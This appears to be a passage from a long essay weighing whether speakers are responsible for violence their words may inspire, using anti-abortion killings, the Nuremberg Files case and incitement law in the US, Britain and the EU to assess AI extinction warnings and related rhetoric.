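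The evidence that O'Reilly influenced Roeder is very weak. Holan, writing five days after the murder, found nobody who said Roeder even watched the programme. Roeder had also been dangerous for years before O'Reilly mentioned Tiller. His former wife said he got involved with anti-government militants in the early 1990s, when he couldn't pay his bills, and took up the anti-abortion cause afterwards. In 1996 police found gunpowder and explosive charges in his car, which she said he had meant for an abortion clinic. An appeals court threw out his conviction because the search was illegal. Also in 1996, he asked to see the doctor at a Kansas City clinic, stared at him for nearly a minute and said, "I've seen you now," according to an activist who knew him.

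Roeder had much closer influences than a man on television. He wrote for a magazine that had printed bomb-making instructions and whose publisher considered it justifiable to kill abortion providers. He attended Tiller's trial and called it a sham. An adviser to Operation Rescue, a group that had campaigned against Tiller for years, admitted giving Roeder the dates of hearings when he phoned. The group denounced the murder and said Roeder had never been a member. He may also have been mentally ill, since a family court had noted a diagnosis of possible schizophrenia.

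At his sentencing, Roeder shouted that the blood of babies was on the court's hands. The phrase resembles O'Reilly's, but opponents of abortion had used similar language for decades. Byron Williams, by contrast, named Glenn Beck as a source and set out to attack an obscure foundation that Beck had singled out.

### Blame, and O'Reilly's answer

Salon conceded that O'Reilly had never advocated violence, but called him "sensationally irresponsible" for using such language about a man who had already been shot, before an audience that included a movement with a history of killing doctors. People for the American Way, a liberal advocacy group, said it was "impossible to separate" the murder from years of violent language, according to Christianity Today's *Blaming Pro-lifers for Tiller's Death* (2009). A columnist quoted in The Week's *George Tiller* went furthest, calling everyone who had ever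 described the clinic as a "murder mill" an accomplice. But an accomplice intends to help commit the crime, and most of those people presumably wanted the clinic closed by law.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The noxious climate* made a more careful complaint. It accepted that the Family Research Council, which Floyd Corkins would attack in 2012, had not wanted anyone to kill Tiller, but objected that the council had presented its own moral verdict as more important than whatever the jury decided. This is a good point, and it applies to O'Reilly too. He had told viewers that a judge threw out evidence against Tiller to be liked at the country club. A listener who believes that a man is murdering children and that the courts are protecting him has in effect been told that lawful methods have failed.

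O'Reilly wrote that Tiller had not deserved his fate and that vigilante killing made it a sad day for the country. But on air he said, "No backpedaling here", according to The Daily Beast's *O'Reilly* (2009). He accused his critics of exploiting the death to silence criticism of abortion, and insisted that everything he had said about Tiller was true. He also claimed that he had only reported a nickname other people used. Holan rated that claim false.

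O'Reilly was right that nobody had connected him to the murder. But he admitted that Tiller had acted within Kansas law, which is hard to reconcile with telling viewers that a jury had let off a murderer. His critics had a strong case that he behaved recklessly, but almost none that he caused Tiller's death. Whether Roeder watched O'Reilly's show matters only to the second accusation, because reckless behavior is wrong even when it harms no one.

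### The Colorado Springs shooting

A second attack has a better documented connection to a particular campaign. In July 2015 the Center for Medical Progress, an anti-abortion group, began releasing videos its members had secretly recorded while posing as buyers from a biotechnology company. The videos showed staff of Planned Parenthood, a large network of clinics, discussing how they supplied fetal tissue to researchers. Investigators found nothing illegal in the practice, and the two sides disputed whether the editing was misleading. On 27 November Robert Lewis Dear killed a police officer and two civilians at a Planned Parenthood clinic in Colorado Springs and injured nine other people. After his arrest he reportedly said "no more baby parts".

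Dear's words are stronger evidence of influence than Roeder's shout about blood, because "baby parts" had become the catchphrase of that summer's campaign. But Dear's hostility to Planned Parenthood predated the campaign. A former wife said he had glued the locks of one of its clinics about 20 years earlier. Judges found him mentally unfit to stand trial, so no jury heard evidence about what had prompted him to act.

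The figures for threats are more informative than the attack itself. The National Abortion Federation, which represents providers, counted one threat of death or harm in 2014 and 94 in 2015. The videos' attributable share would be 93/94, or 99 per cent, if nothing else had changed, but the shooting itself may have inspired threats, and clinics were probably watching for them more closely. Annual totals also don't show how many threats came before July. Still, better record-keeping can hardly explain a jump of that size, and the videos seem likely to have led to many of the threats.

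JoAnn Windholz, a Colorado legislator, responded to the shooting by calling Planned Parenthood its "true instigator". She also said that violence is never the answer. Blaming the victims still gives the next attacker an excuse, and thezvi warns people who fear AI against doing it.

### The closest parallel to the AI dispute

Opponents of abortion believe that mass killing is under way and that the law permits it. People who warn about extinction from AI hold a similar belief, except that they think the killing is still to come and that the law lets companies prepare it. In both disputes, critics say that anyone who really held the belief would turn to violence.

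After Tiller's murder, William Saletan wrote in Slate that if unborn children are morally equal to born ones, the killer had "stopped a mass murderer from killing again" where the legal system had failed. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, argued that anyone who literally considers abortion murder, and isn't a pacifist, should not be horrified by Tiller's killing the way they would be by any other murder. Krishnan's remark about the "logical outcome" of fearing AI is a shorter version of the same argument. The libertarian writer Julian Sanchez set out Saletan's reasoning, including its conclusion that opponents of abortion who shrink from violence must not quite believe what they say. He granted that it made some sense in the abstract but wasn't persuaded.

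The American Spectator's *Yes, Pro-Lifers Are Consistent to Condemn Killing* answered that people must still obey laws against murder when their government permits one kind of killing, even in Nazi Germany. That is too simple, since many people admire the Germans who tried to kill Hitler. *Murder Still Isn't Pro-Life*, in the same magazine, gave a better reason. Roeder had no civil authority to use force for the common good, and he wasn't defending himself or his family. Yudkowsky relies on a similar distinction when he says that only law can prevent extinction. Believers can accept this distinction without doubting their belief if they recognize that many other people are equally sure that someone else is a mass murderer, and that nobody would be safe if they all acted on it.

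Tens of millions of Americans regard abortion as murder, and nearly all of them reject violence. The National Right to Life Committee and the Catholic bishops condemned Roeder at once. From 1993 to 2009, anti-abortion attackers killed eight people in the United States. The belief alone doesn't make a typical person violent, but those eight murders led doctors to wear body armour.

O'Reilly attacked one man by name, in a city where anyone could find his clinic and his church, whereas a forecast about superintelligence describes what a technology would do, whoever builds it. The anti-abortion movement also had a faction that openly supported murder. The Army of God, a loose network of militants, called Roeder, Tiller's killer, an American hero, and he had admired a statement it promoted that endorsed killing abortion providers. The main groups that warn about AI have no such faction, and O'Reilly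 had far more reason to expect an attack than Yudkowsky did when writing for TIME in 2023.

Killing Tiller achieved much of what Roeder wanted, since Wichita then had no abortion provider until 2013. Leaders who opposed abortion therefore could not honestly tell their followers that violence would be futile, as Yudkowsky tells his, so they had to say that it is wrong.

### When a listener makes his own choice

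John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known example of how the same words can be more dangerous in one setting than another. A newspaper may print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, he wrote, but the state may punish someone who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. Mill didn't think the printed version was harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that he thought other people should have the chance to answer it, and there is no time to do that when a mob is at the door.

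O'Reilly's broadcasts were closer to the newspaper article in Mill's corn-dealer example than to the speech before a mob, because his viewers were at home and had weeks or years to hear the other side. The example works less well for a lone reader, who can return to an accusation every night for months and easily find the target's address online. With nobody there to disagree, he may never hear the other side, even though he has plenty of time to.

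The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a stronger protection for speakers in 1972. If a broadcaster convinces a listener that a doctor deserves to die, and the listener kills the doctor, Scanlon argued that the state may punish the killer. But it may not use the killing to justify banning the broadcast if the only connection is that the broadcast led the listener to think the act worth doing. He reasoned that people who regard themselves as autonomous would not let a government decide which arguments they may hear. He would have let the state ban technical help, such as a recipe for home-made nerve gas, because it supplies the means of killing and not an argument for it. A list of home addresses seems closer to the recipe than to an argument.

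Scanlon later gave up much of this theory because it appeared to rule out laws against deceptive advertising, which also work by controlling what people come to believe. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) called his appeal to autonomy mistaken and "implausibly broad". He still holds that governments may not restrict political speech on the grounds that it will give citizens false beliefs, but he now defends this by weighing interests. People need to be able to make up their own minds, and a government with such a power would threaten that. Other interests should then be weighed too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the objection that autonomous people also have an interest in not being murdered by someone whom a speaker has stirred up.

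In *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) thinks Scanlon abandoned a good idea and defends a more modest version of it, with special rules for advertising, defamation and a few other cases. But both versions are about when somebody may restrict speech, so neither implies that speakers have behaved well just because it would be wrong to silence them.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré imagined a man who drops a lit cigarette in some bracken and starts a small fire. As it is dying out, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on it, and the forest burns down. Most people would say that the stranger burned the forest. Hart and Honoré argued more generally that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the causal chain from the first person to the harm. Roeder's act was of this kind, since he planned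 the murder and understood what he was doing. The principle therefore gives a clear reason to say that he, not O'Reilly, killed Tiller.

People are sometimes responsible for what others freely choose to do. A decorator who leaves a client's front door unlocked may have to answer for a burglary, because locking the door was meant to prevent one. Someone who persuades another person to commit a crime may also share responsibility for it.

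The principle also has an odd consequence for attackers who are mentally ill. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic when he allegedly threw the firebomb, as his lawyer says, his act was less free and less informed, so it breaks the chain of causation less clearly. This might seem to shift some responsibility back to whoever frightened him. But psychosis also makes a listener's response much harder to foresee, and it would be strange to hold a writer responsible for a delusion that no ordinary reader would form. A speaker who knows that a particular follower is in crisis, however, should take much more care with that person.

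### A duty to refrain

The political theorist Jeffrey Howard thinks philosophers have spent too long on whether people have a right to engage in dangerous speech. In the British Academy's *Should we ban dangerous speech?*, he argues that without "a compelling reason" people owe it to the innocent not to say things that risk inspiring others to harm them. The listener's free choice does not remove this duty. Most people would agree that a man should have a good reason before telling his violent brother that a neighbour has been cheating him, because he can expect trouble.

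Howard (2019) separates the duty from its enforcement, which depends on practical matters such as whether officials would make mistakes or abuse their power. He also takes seriously the chilling effect, in which fear of punishment deters lawful speech. A society might therefore leave even seriously wrong speech unpunished and rely on criticism instead. Mill similarly thought that the law should not restrain abusive language, but that the public should condemn anyone who argued with malice or dishonesty, whichever side they were on.

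Howard's duty would be absurdly strict if it covered every risk, however small, since even an accurate story about a polluter slightly raises the chance that someone attacks him. Whether a speaker violates it therefore depends heavily on what counts as a compelling reason and on how large and obvious the risk is.

The speaker's intent matters most. A broadcaster who hopes for a murder and picks his words to get one is nearly as bad as someone who asks for it outright. Few speakers are like that, and O'Reilly apparently wasn't, so the argument is usually about what they could foresee. Tiller had already been shot once, so another attack was easy to foresee. The first writer to accuse an obscure official has no such warning and can be forgiven more easily.

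A statement can be true without the public needing it enough to justify the danger, as when a newspaper prints the address of someone who has just been attacked. But the public may badly need to hear a harsh truth. First Things' *Murder is Wrong*, by an opponent of abortion who condemned Tiller's murder, recalls how the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison promised in 1831 to be "as harsh as truth". That August, Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia, and Southern politicians blamed Garrison's newspaper, though nobody showed that Turner had read it. Garrison was a pacifist, slavery was as evil as he said, and millions of enslaved people needed somebody to say so. It would have been wrong to ask him to stop because an attack was foreseeable.

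A speaker's choice of words affects the risk separately from the message. O'Reilly could have told viewers that he thought Tiller performed late abortions for trivial reasons and that Kansas should forbid this. That would have given them enough to write to a legislator, and calling Tiller a "baby killer" added only hatred. Naming individuals concentrates the danger on them, so a speaker needs a better reason to name a person than to criticise a practice. Speakers sometimes have one, for instance when a particular official has lied.

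### A forecast and an accusation about AI

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is fairly defensible as a statement. Yudkowsky and Soares plainly don't want anyone to attack AI executives. The public needs to hear a forecast like this if it has a reasonable chance of being right, because voters can't ask for protection from a danger nobody has described. The statement names no one, although a reader can easily find out who is trying to build the technology. Its weakest part is the wording. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that everyone's death was the "most likely result", but the title leaves out that qualification. Authors have always simplified their titles, but this one makes people remember the most frightening version of the claim.

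Guido Reichstadter's statement about OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead", does much worse. He too may have wanted only peaceful protest, though his post about putting bullets through developers' heads makes that harder to believe. The statement is almost certainly false even if the forecast is true, and nobody needs it to understand the danger or support a ban. It also singles out the staff of one company with a known address.

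Violence is easier to foresee now than when the forecast and the accusation first appeared, because anyone who repeats them now knows that a man who feared extinction is accused of trying to kill Altman. That is a very good reason to withdraw the accusation, though not the forecast.

### What a speaker owes if the warning is true

If superintelligence would kill everyone, people with good evidence for this would be wrong to keep quiet. A small risk that somebody attacks an executive could not justify their silence.

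But this justifies only the warning itself and the language needed to convey it. Someone who finds a cinema on fire should raise the alarm even though people may be hurt in the rush for the doors, but need not accuse the projectionist of trying to burn them alive. If two versions of a warning would persuade equally many voters, the truth of the warning does not excuse choosing the one more likely to get somebody killed. The choice is harder when the more dangerous version also persuades more people. Campaigners may sincerely believe that "murderer" gets attention that "reckless" does not, but they would need some evidence, since angry language can put off the officials they have to convince.

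Speakers who warn about AI doom should also plainly state the moral objection to violence wherever they give the warning. O'Reilly's "Can't be vigilantes" came straight after a remark about getting his hands on Tiller, which he called a figure of speech. A viewer could take "Can't be vigilantes" as a condemnation of violence or as a hint that he didn't mean it. Howard's *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech* derives a duty to answer dangerous speech from the ordinary duty to rescue people from harm. Speakers whom frightened listeners already trust are often best placed to do this, because those listeners have stopped believing the other side. If such a speaker learns that a follower is planning violence, the duty to rescue clearly includes calling the police, as Stop AI's members did.

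### What a speaker owes if the warning is false but sincere

A sincere speaker can't tell from his own conviction which situation this is, so all the precautions above still apply. Because he could be wrong, he also has a duty to check his claim. The more alarming the claim and the larger the audience, the more checking it needs. A researcher who has studied the evidence for years, states how confident he is and answers his strongest critics has done what anyone can reasonably ask. If his forecast turns out to be wrong and somebody has been hurt, he will have good reason for regret, but he will not have been reckless. A commentator who repeats the forecast word for word to a million people because it gets attention deserves more blame.

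Godfrey-Smith similarly objects to treating honest error as a disease that officials should suppress, since everyone is "groping forward" on difficult subjects. He is much less tolerant of deliberate deceit. This seems right as a policy for governments, but speakers shouldn't be satisfied with their own sincerity, because people can stay sincere by avoiding anything that might change their minds.

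Speakers also have much less excuse for getting a claim wrong when it is easy to check. O'Reilly could have looked up the charges against Tiller in a few minutes, but he couldn't have searched the records to find out whether a fetus has the same moral status as a child. Similarly, it takes little thought to see that OpenAI's employees don't want to die, while experts may argue for years about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

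Speakers who put dates on their forecasts also have an obligation to revise them. In 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI spoke of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. If nothing has happened by the end of 2029, that will be some evidence that the risk was smaller than she thought, though it won't prove she was wrong to speak of one. She would then owe frightened followers an explanation before giving them another date.

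## The Nuremberg Files case and the law of incitement

A speaker who never checks an alarming claim may deserve blame, but American courts punish speech only in a few narrow circumstances. Another abortion dispute tested those limits. In 1999 an Oregon jury awarded $107.5 million against anti-abortion activists, according to the Feminist Majority Foundation. The activists had published two posters and helped create a website, none of which openly threatened anyone.

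### Three murders and a list of names

In March 1993 Michael Griffin shot and killed David Gunn as the doctor arrived at an abortion clinic in Pensacola, Florida. Abortion opponents had circulated a "WANTED" poster with Gunn's photograph and address. That August someone shot George Patterson, another doctor who had appeared on a poster and who ran the clinic where Gunn had worked. In July 1994 Paul Hill murdered a third doctor, John Britton, after helping to prepare an "unWANTED" poster about him. This history comes from the 2002 appeal judgment in *Planned Parenthood of the Columbia/Willamette, Inc. v. American Coalition of Life Activists*, as published by Justia.

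Many anti-abortion activists condemned the murders. Some who approved of using force broke away and founded the American Coalition of Life Activists (ACLA). In January 1995 ACLA presented a poster headed "GUILTY", which accused 13 doctors of crimes against humanity and gave some of their home addresses. It offered $5,000 for information leading to their arrest, conviction and loss of their medical licences. The next day the FBI offered the doctors protection and advised them to wear bulletproof vests. In August ACLA released a similar poster about Robert Crist, another doctor who performed abortions.

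The group then compiled the Nuremberg Files, a set of dossiers for the trials it hoped for once public opinion turned against abortion. Neal Horsley, an activist whom the doctors did not sue, ran the website that published them from January 1997. The site listed about 200 people as abortion providers, and another 200 as judges, politicians and other supporters of abortion rights. Its key explained that a provider's name in black type meant the person was working, grey meant wounded, and a line through the name meant dead. The site had struck out Gunn, Patterson and Britton.

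Four doctors and two clinics sued under a federal law that forbids intimidating abortion providers with threats of force. One of the doctors, Warren Hern, testified that he expected his murder to follow the poster "as night follows day". Andrew Burnett, an ACLA director, conceded that he would be afraid too if he performed abortions.

### The 2002 ruling and the dissent

In March 2001 three appeal judges threw out the verdict. They thought the jury might have punished ACLA for drawing violent strangers' attention to the doctors rather than for threatening to hurt anyone itself. They held that the First Amendment protects drawing such attention. The doctors asked a larger panel of the same court to reconsider, and in May 2002 it restored the verdict by six votes to five (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Appeals court deems anti-abortion site threat*).

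Judge Pamela Rymer, writing for the majority, defined a true threat as a statement that a reasonable speaker would expect its targets to take as a serious expression of intent to harm them. The words on ACLA's posters expressed no such intent. But three doctors had been killed after appearing on posters, so by 1995 the format had come to mean "You'll be shot or killed". Rymer compared the posters to two Ryder rental trucks that an activist had parked outside a clinic in an earlier case. Everyone there knew that the Oklahoma City bomber had used a Ryder truck.

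The ruling did not restrict most of ACLA's speech. Its members could still argue that killing abortion providers was justified and collect dossiers. The majority found a true threat only in the two posters and in the listing of the four doctors on the Nuremberg Files, a site that tallied casualties. It said the First Amendment protected the rest of the site, and it told the trial judge to reconsider the punitive damages. The Justice Department later advised the Supreme Court not to take the case, saying in its filing, *American Coalition v. Planned Parenthood*, that the appeals court had used the correct standard. The Court declined to hear it.

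Judge Alex Kozinski argued in dissent that a true threat must warn of harm that the speaker controls. Telling a visitor that muggers will rob him if he goes down a certain street after dark is not a threat unless the speaker or his associates are the muggers. Kozinski thought the evidence did not show that ACLA had threatened the doctors in this sense. Judge Stephen Reinhardt added that public political speech deserves more protection than a private threat, and he accused the majority of abandoning that principle.

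Kozinski's rule is easier to apply, but it would let a group exploit murders committed by other people. After each killing, the group could publish a new poster, knowing that the doctor on it would fear for his life and might quit, and it would not be liable as long as it had no link to the gunmen. Rymer's rule prevents this, but it lets strangers change the legal meaning of a speaker's words. She accepted that the first poster about Gunn might have been purely political, but under her rule a nearly identical poster became a threat two years later because of crimes its publishers had not committed. That seems fair to ACLA, which knew about the murders, copied the format anyway and, the trial judge found, intended to threaten, but it would be unfair to someone who had never heard of the earlier posters.

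The Supreme Court has since given such people some protection. From 2014 to 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician he had never met. Some suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. A Colorado court convicted him based on how a reasonable person would understand the messages, and sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. In June 2023 the Supreme Court vacated the judgment by seven votes to two, according to the U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary*. It held in *Counterman v. Colorado* that prosecutors must also show that the speaker was at least reckless. *The Mens Rea of True Threats* (2025) explains that a reckless speaker understands that others may find the words threatening and consciously disregards a substantial risk of causing harm.

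The Nuremberg Files case would probably have the same outcome under this rule. The law the doctors sued under already required an intent to intimidate, which is harder to prove than recklessness. ACLA also knew the effect such posters had on doctors, since an allied group's magazine had reported that many doctors quit in fear after Gunn's murder.

### Incitement and the problem of timing

Threat law protects people from fear, whereas incitement law concerns what an audience may do after hearing the speech. The leading case is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of "revengeance" if what he saw as the suppression of white people continued. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is "likely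 to incite or produce such action".

This test requires intent, imminence and likelihood. The intent requirement is stricter than in threat cases. According to a summary in Reason, the speaker's purpose must be to bring about the lawless action, so recklessness is not enough. The action must also be about to happen, and the speech must be likely to produce it. A man who urges a bored crowd to riot is therefore protected if nobody would do what he says.

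In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court showed how strictly it reads the imminence requirement. As police cleared anti-war demonstrators from a street in Bloomington, Gregory Hess shouted that they would take the street again, or take it later (witnesses differed). Indiana convicted him of disorderly conduct. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hess v. Indiana (1973)* explains that the justices overturned the conviction because, at worst, he had advocated illegal action at some indefinite future time. He also hadn't addressed any particular person or group. Three justices dissented but did not question the rule. They thought the evidence allowed the state's courts to find that he wanted immediate action.

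These elements exclude stochastic terrorism almost by definition. Under the theory, nobody can predict who will attack or when, but a prosecutor has to show that an attack was likely and imminent. The invented broadcast, for example, doubles the number of attacks from one a year to two. If the extra attack is equally likely to come on any day of the year, the chance of it coming the day after the broadcast is roughly 0.3 per cent. The attack is therefore neither likely nor imminent, and even a broadcaster who privately hoped for it would not be guilty of incitement.

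The law leaves this gap deliberately. While there is still time to argue, other people can answer the speaker, as Mill wanted, and the government cannot use a stranger's crime as a reason to jail its critics. But a patient agitator who wants someone killed can avoid prosecution by never suggesting a time.

### Paying for a stranger's violence

A victim can also sue for damages, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction. The main limit on such suits comes from a case about a boycott of white merchants in Claiborne County, Mississippi, which began in 1966. Its leader, Charles Evers, gave speeches about breaking the necks of people who ignored the boycott, and warned that the sheriff could not sleep beside them at night. There was some violence, and the merchants sued. A Mississippi court awarded them all their losses over seven years.

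In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award. *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* gives three grounds on which Evers might have been liable for what others did: he authorised, directed or ratified a specific wrongful act; his speeches were likely to incite lawless action that then followed "within a reasonable period"; or his speeches were evidence that he had given violent instructions elsewhere. The merchants could not establish any of these. Nearly all the violence in 1966 came weeks or months after his speech that April, and the trial judge had found none after his speeches in 1969. The justices acknowledged that if violence had followed his strong language, they would have faced "a substantial question" about his liability.

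The court also held that the merchants could not collect damages from people just because they had attended meetings of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the civil-rights group behind the boycott, and that no one has a legal duty to "repudiate" violence unless they would already be liable for it. PauseAI is therefore not liable for the attack on Altman's home just because the suspect posted on its server, and it would not have become liable by keeping quiet afterwards.

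If Altman sued Yudkowsky and Soares over their book, he would almost certainly lose. They did not direct the attack, and they reject violence. The book also came out about seven months before the attack, a much longer gap than the weeks that helped protect Evers.

A case about a Black Lives Matter protest has made the law less certain. In July 2016 someone at a demonstration in Baton Rouge threw a rock or a piece of concrete at John Ford, a police officer, and badly injured his face. Nobody has identified the attacker. Ford sued DeRay Mckesson, a prominent activist at the protest, for leading it negligently. Louisiana's highest court held in 2022 that state law recognises a duty not to "negligently precipitate the crime of a third party". A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024 because it lacked evidence and violated the First Amendment.

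In March 2026 a federal appeals panel voted two to one to reverse this decision and send the case to a jury. In *Ford v. McKesson*, Judge Edith Jones (2026) relied on Ford's testimony that Mckesson had ordered protesters into the road. Mckesson knew from earlier protests that blocking a highway could lead to clashes with police, so Jones thought a jury could find that he should have foreseen the violence. She added that *Counterman* "changes nothing", because it concerned criminal threats.

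In the Fifth Circuit's *Ford v. Mckesson* (2026), the judges then voted ten to six against a rehearing by the full court. Judge Don Willett, writing for the six, pointed out that Ford had admitted he could not hear what Mckesson said to the crowd. Willett also saw no evidence that the unknown attacker had heard Mckesson, followed him or even supported the protest. He argued that intending to block traffic does not mean intending to break an officer's jaw. Judge James Ho replied that the First Amendment protects "protest, not trespass".

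Willett seems to have the better argument. The panel's ruling gives less protection to the speaker with the more peaceful message. Someone who urges people to stand in a road can owe damages for a stranger's assault because he was careless, while someone who openly urges violence is liable only if he intends it and it is likely and imminent. Ho is right that blocking a road is illegal, but a court could punish Mckesson for that without making him pay for the injury the rock caused.

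The ACLU (2026), which represents Mckesson, asked the Supreme Court on 20 November to review the case. If the justices refuse, a jury can hear it. For now the ruling applies to federal courts in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. A group like Stop AI would face a real risk of liability if it led a blockade in Louisiana and somebody in the crowd attacked a guard. In the other two states, a victim would first have to show that state law recognises a similar duty. The ruling should not affect forecasters, who lead nobody into an illegal act. But Ford's claim and the charge against AI warnings both depend on the idea that a speaker should be held responsible for violence he could have foreseen.

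### Five statements about AI

The First Amendment clearly protects the forecast "If anyone builds it, everyone dies." The forecast doesn't advocate lawless action, so it isn't incitement, and a court wouldn't need to consider imminence. It isn't a threat either, because the speaker is warning of harm that he wants to prevent. The majority and the dissent in the Nuremberg Files case both said that a doctor who tells a patient "You have cancer and will die within six months" is not making a threat. An extinction forecast is the same kind of statement, however frightening.

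**"These people are attempting to murder us"** is almost certainly lawful too in an essay or on a placard. The speaker accuses people of a crime but doesn't call for an attack on them or threaten one. Rymer treated even the claim that abortion providers are "killers who deserve death too" as a political message that ACLA was free to express.

The accusation could be incitement if someone shouted it to an angry crowd outside an executive's house, hoping the crowd would break in. A person named in the accusation might also sue for defamation, but the suit would usually fail because courts tend to treat heated accusations as exaggeration, not statements of fact. A well-known executive would also have to meet the standard of proof that Palin faced when she sued the New York Times. Horsley, who ran the Nuremberg Files website, lost such a suit after a television host in effect called him an "accomplice"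 in the murder of abortion providers, according to Women's eNews' *Anti-Abortion Leader Loses Two Court Fights* (2002). The same leniency would help people who accuse AI campaigners of causing the attack on Altman.

Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on data centres under a treaty is almost certainly lawful in the United States. He asked governments to negotiate an agreement, which could take years, and to use force only if a country defied it. Even if such a strike would violate international law, it was neither imminent nor likely when he wrote. The proposal is also not a threat, because he has no means of carrying out an airstrike.

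**A post saying that AI developers deserve to be shot** is probably lawful, but it is the most uncertain of the five. Reichstadter's version said that many developers "would have a bullet put through their head" if people took precautions in proportion to the danger. It set no time, so *Hess* would protect it from a charge of incitement even if a jury decided that he wanted somebody to shoot them. It also named nobody, and Rymer's remark about "killers who deserve death too" concerned very similar speech.

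A prosecutor would have a much better case if the writer sent the post to a particular researcher or put it beside a photograph of her house. The question would then be whether he knew she might take it as a threat and went ahead anyway. The firebombing in April 2026 would give her more reason to be afraid, but one attack is far from the pattern that turned ACLA's posters into threats. If three AI researchers had been murdered soon after their faces appeared on posters, a fourth poster might be illegal even if it didn't mention shooting.

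A document that urges readers to kill named people and gives their addresses might not count as incitement, even though its author plainly wants the killings. If he sets no date and his readers are strangers scattered across the country, a court could decide that the violence was not imminent. He would have little else to protect him. If he published the document or it reached the people on the list, they could hardly take it as anything but a serious threat, and he could hardly claim not to have realised this. If he announced that he was attacking one of them himself, he would probably meet even Kozinski's stricter definition. Urging the killings might also be solicitation, the crime of asking someone to commit a particular offence and meaning it. Courts don't generally require that offence to be imminent.

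The document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama fits this description, but the two federal charges against him are for the attack and his incendiary devices. The First Amendment still allows prosecutors to use the document as evidence of his motive and intent. Similarly, a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of Stop AI, for chaining OpenAI's doors, not for the group's claim that the company was attempting to murder everyone.

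### Broader laws in Britain and the European Union

British law doesn't require that violence be imminent or likely. Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that a reasonable person would be likely to understand as directly or indirectly encouraging members of the public to commit terrorism. The publisher must intend to encourage them or be reckless about it, but no one has to actually be encouraged. Indirect encouragement includes glorifying past or future terrorism in a way that suggests the audience should copy it. The maximum sentence is 15 years. An earlier act defines terrorism broadly enough to include murdering AI executives to advance a political cause.

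An extinction forecast should still be legal in Britain. A prosecutor might borrow Krishnan's argument that violence is the "logical outcome" of the forecast and say that the forecaster was reckless about unstable readers. But recklessness matters only if the statement meets the first test, and a reasonable person doesn't understand "everyone will die" as encouragement to kill someone. The accusation of attempted murder is somewhat riskier because a reader might infer a right of self-defence, but it would probably be legal on its own. Publishing either statement alongside praise for the man who firebombed Altman's home would be much riskier.

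British and American law differ most on the post about shooting developers. The post presents future killings as a sensible precaution, and a jury could well decide that it encourages them. If its author knew that readers might take it as encouragement and posted it anyway, he could not defend himself by saying that he was only illustrating the scale of the danger. He would clearly commit a crime if he published the document with names and addresses.

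The British definition of terrorism covers the use of explosives for a political cause anywhere in the world, and it has no explicit exception for governments. Read literally, it might include Yudkowsky's proposed airstrike on a foreign data centre. A court would probably look for a way to exclude military action under a treaty, and the director of public prosecutions would have to approve the case first. Even so, a writer in London who proposed such a treaty might have to rely on the prosecutor's judgment to avoid being charged.

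The European Union's rule is narrower than Britain's. Article 5 of its 2017 directive on combating terrorism requires member states to punish people who distribute a message to the public with the intent to incite a terrorist offence. The message must advocate such an offence, directly or indirectly, and create a danger that somebody will commit one. Under the preamble, the offence does not cover radical or controversial views in public debate on sensitive political questions. The preamble also leaves the official activities of a state's armed forces to international law.

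The extinction forecast and the treaty proposal should both be legal under this article. The accusation of attempted murder should be too, unless a prosecutor could show that its author was trying to provoke an attack. The post about shooting developers would be an offence only if its author meant to incite violence and the post created a real danger of it, which would be hard to prove from one conditional sentence. The document that urges readers to kill people at listed addresses would easily qualify as an offence if its author distributed it to the public.

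The directive sets only a minimum, and some member states go further. France, for instance, punishes people who publicly praise terrorist acts. If French prosecutors regarded the attack on Altman's home as terrorism, someone in Paris who cheered it on Instagram would be in far more legal danger than someone who published a book there predicting that AI will kill everyone.

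## Eco-terrorism and climate terrorists: labels placed on environmental protest

Laws against encouraging or praising terrorism apply only once someone has decided that an act is terrorism. Police chiefs, politicians and prosecutors often publicly call an act terrorism long before a court rules on it. In the United States, they first used the word for people who burned down buildings on behalf of animals and forests, and later for some activists who had not committed arson. Critics call this the Green Scare, after the Red Scares in which the government pursued communists. In 2022, Germans argued over applying the label to protesters who glued themselves to roads.

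### Arson without deaths

The Animal Liberation Front (ALF) and the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) barely existed as organisations. Anyone who released laboratory animals or burned a building for the cause could claim the act in their name, and cells might know nothing about each other. In October 1998 a cell set fire to a ski resort at Vail, Colorado, that was expanding into possible lynx habitat, causing about $12 million in damage. In 2003 a fire destroyed an unfinished apartment complex in San Diego, at a cost of perhaps $50 million, and a banner at the scene read "If you build it, we will burn it". This threat is worded much like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is a forecast.

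The FBI estimated in 2004 that such attacks had cost at least $110 million since 1976. Steins (2005) pointed out in *FBI Targets Eco-Terrorists* that the attacks had killed no one in the United States. The arsonists mostly chose empty buildings at night, but the lack of deaths was partly luck, because they could never be certain that a building was empty and firefighters had to go in afterwards.

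### The FBI's ranking

In May 2005, John Lewis, a senior FBI counterterrorism official, told a Senate committee that the two movements were among "today's most serious domestic terrorism threats". In his prepared text, *Statement of John E. Lewis* (2005), he counted more than 1,200 crimes between January 1990 and June 2004, or about 80 a year. He accepted that most of the extremists had avoided violence against people, but saw signs that this was changing. One extremist had recently called it "morally justifiable" to use violence against someone who regularly killed thousands of animals, if nothing else would stop him.

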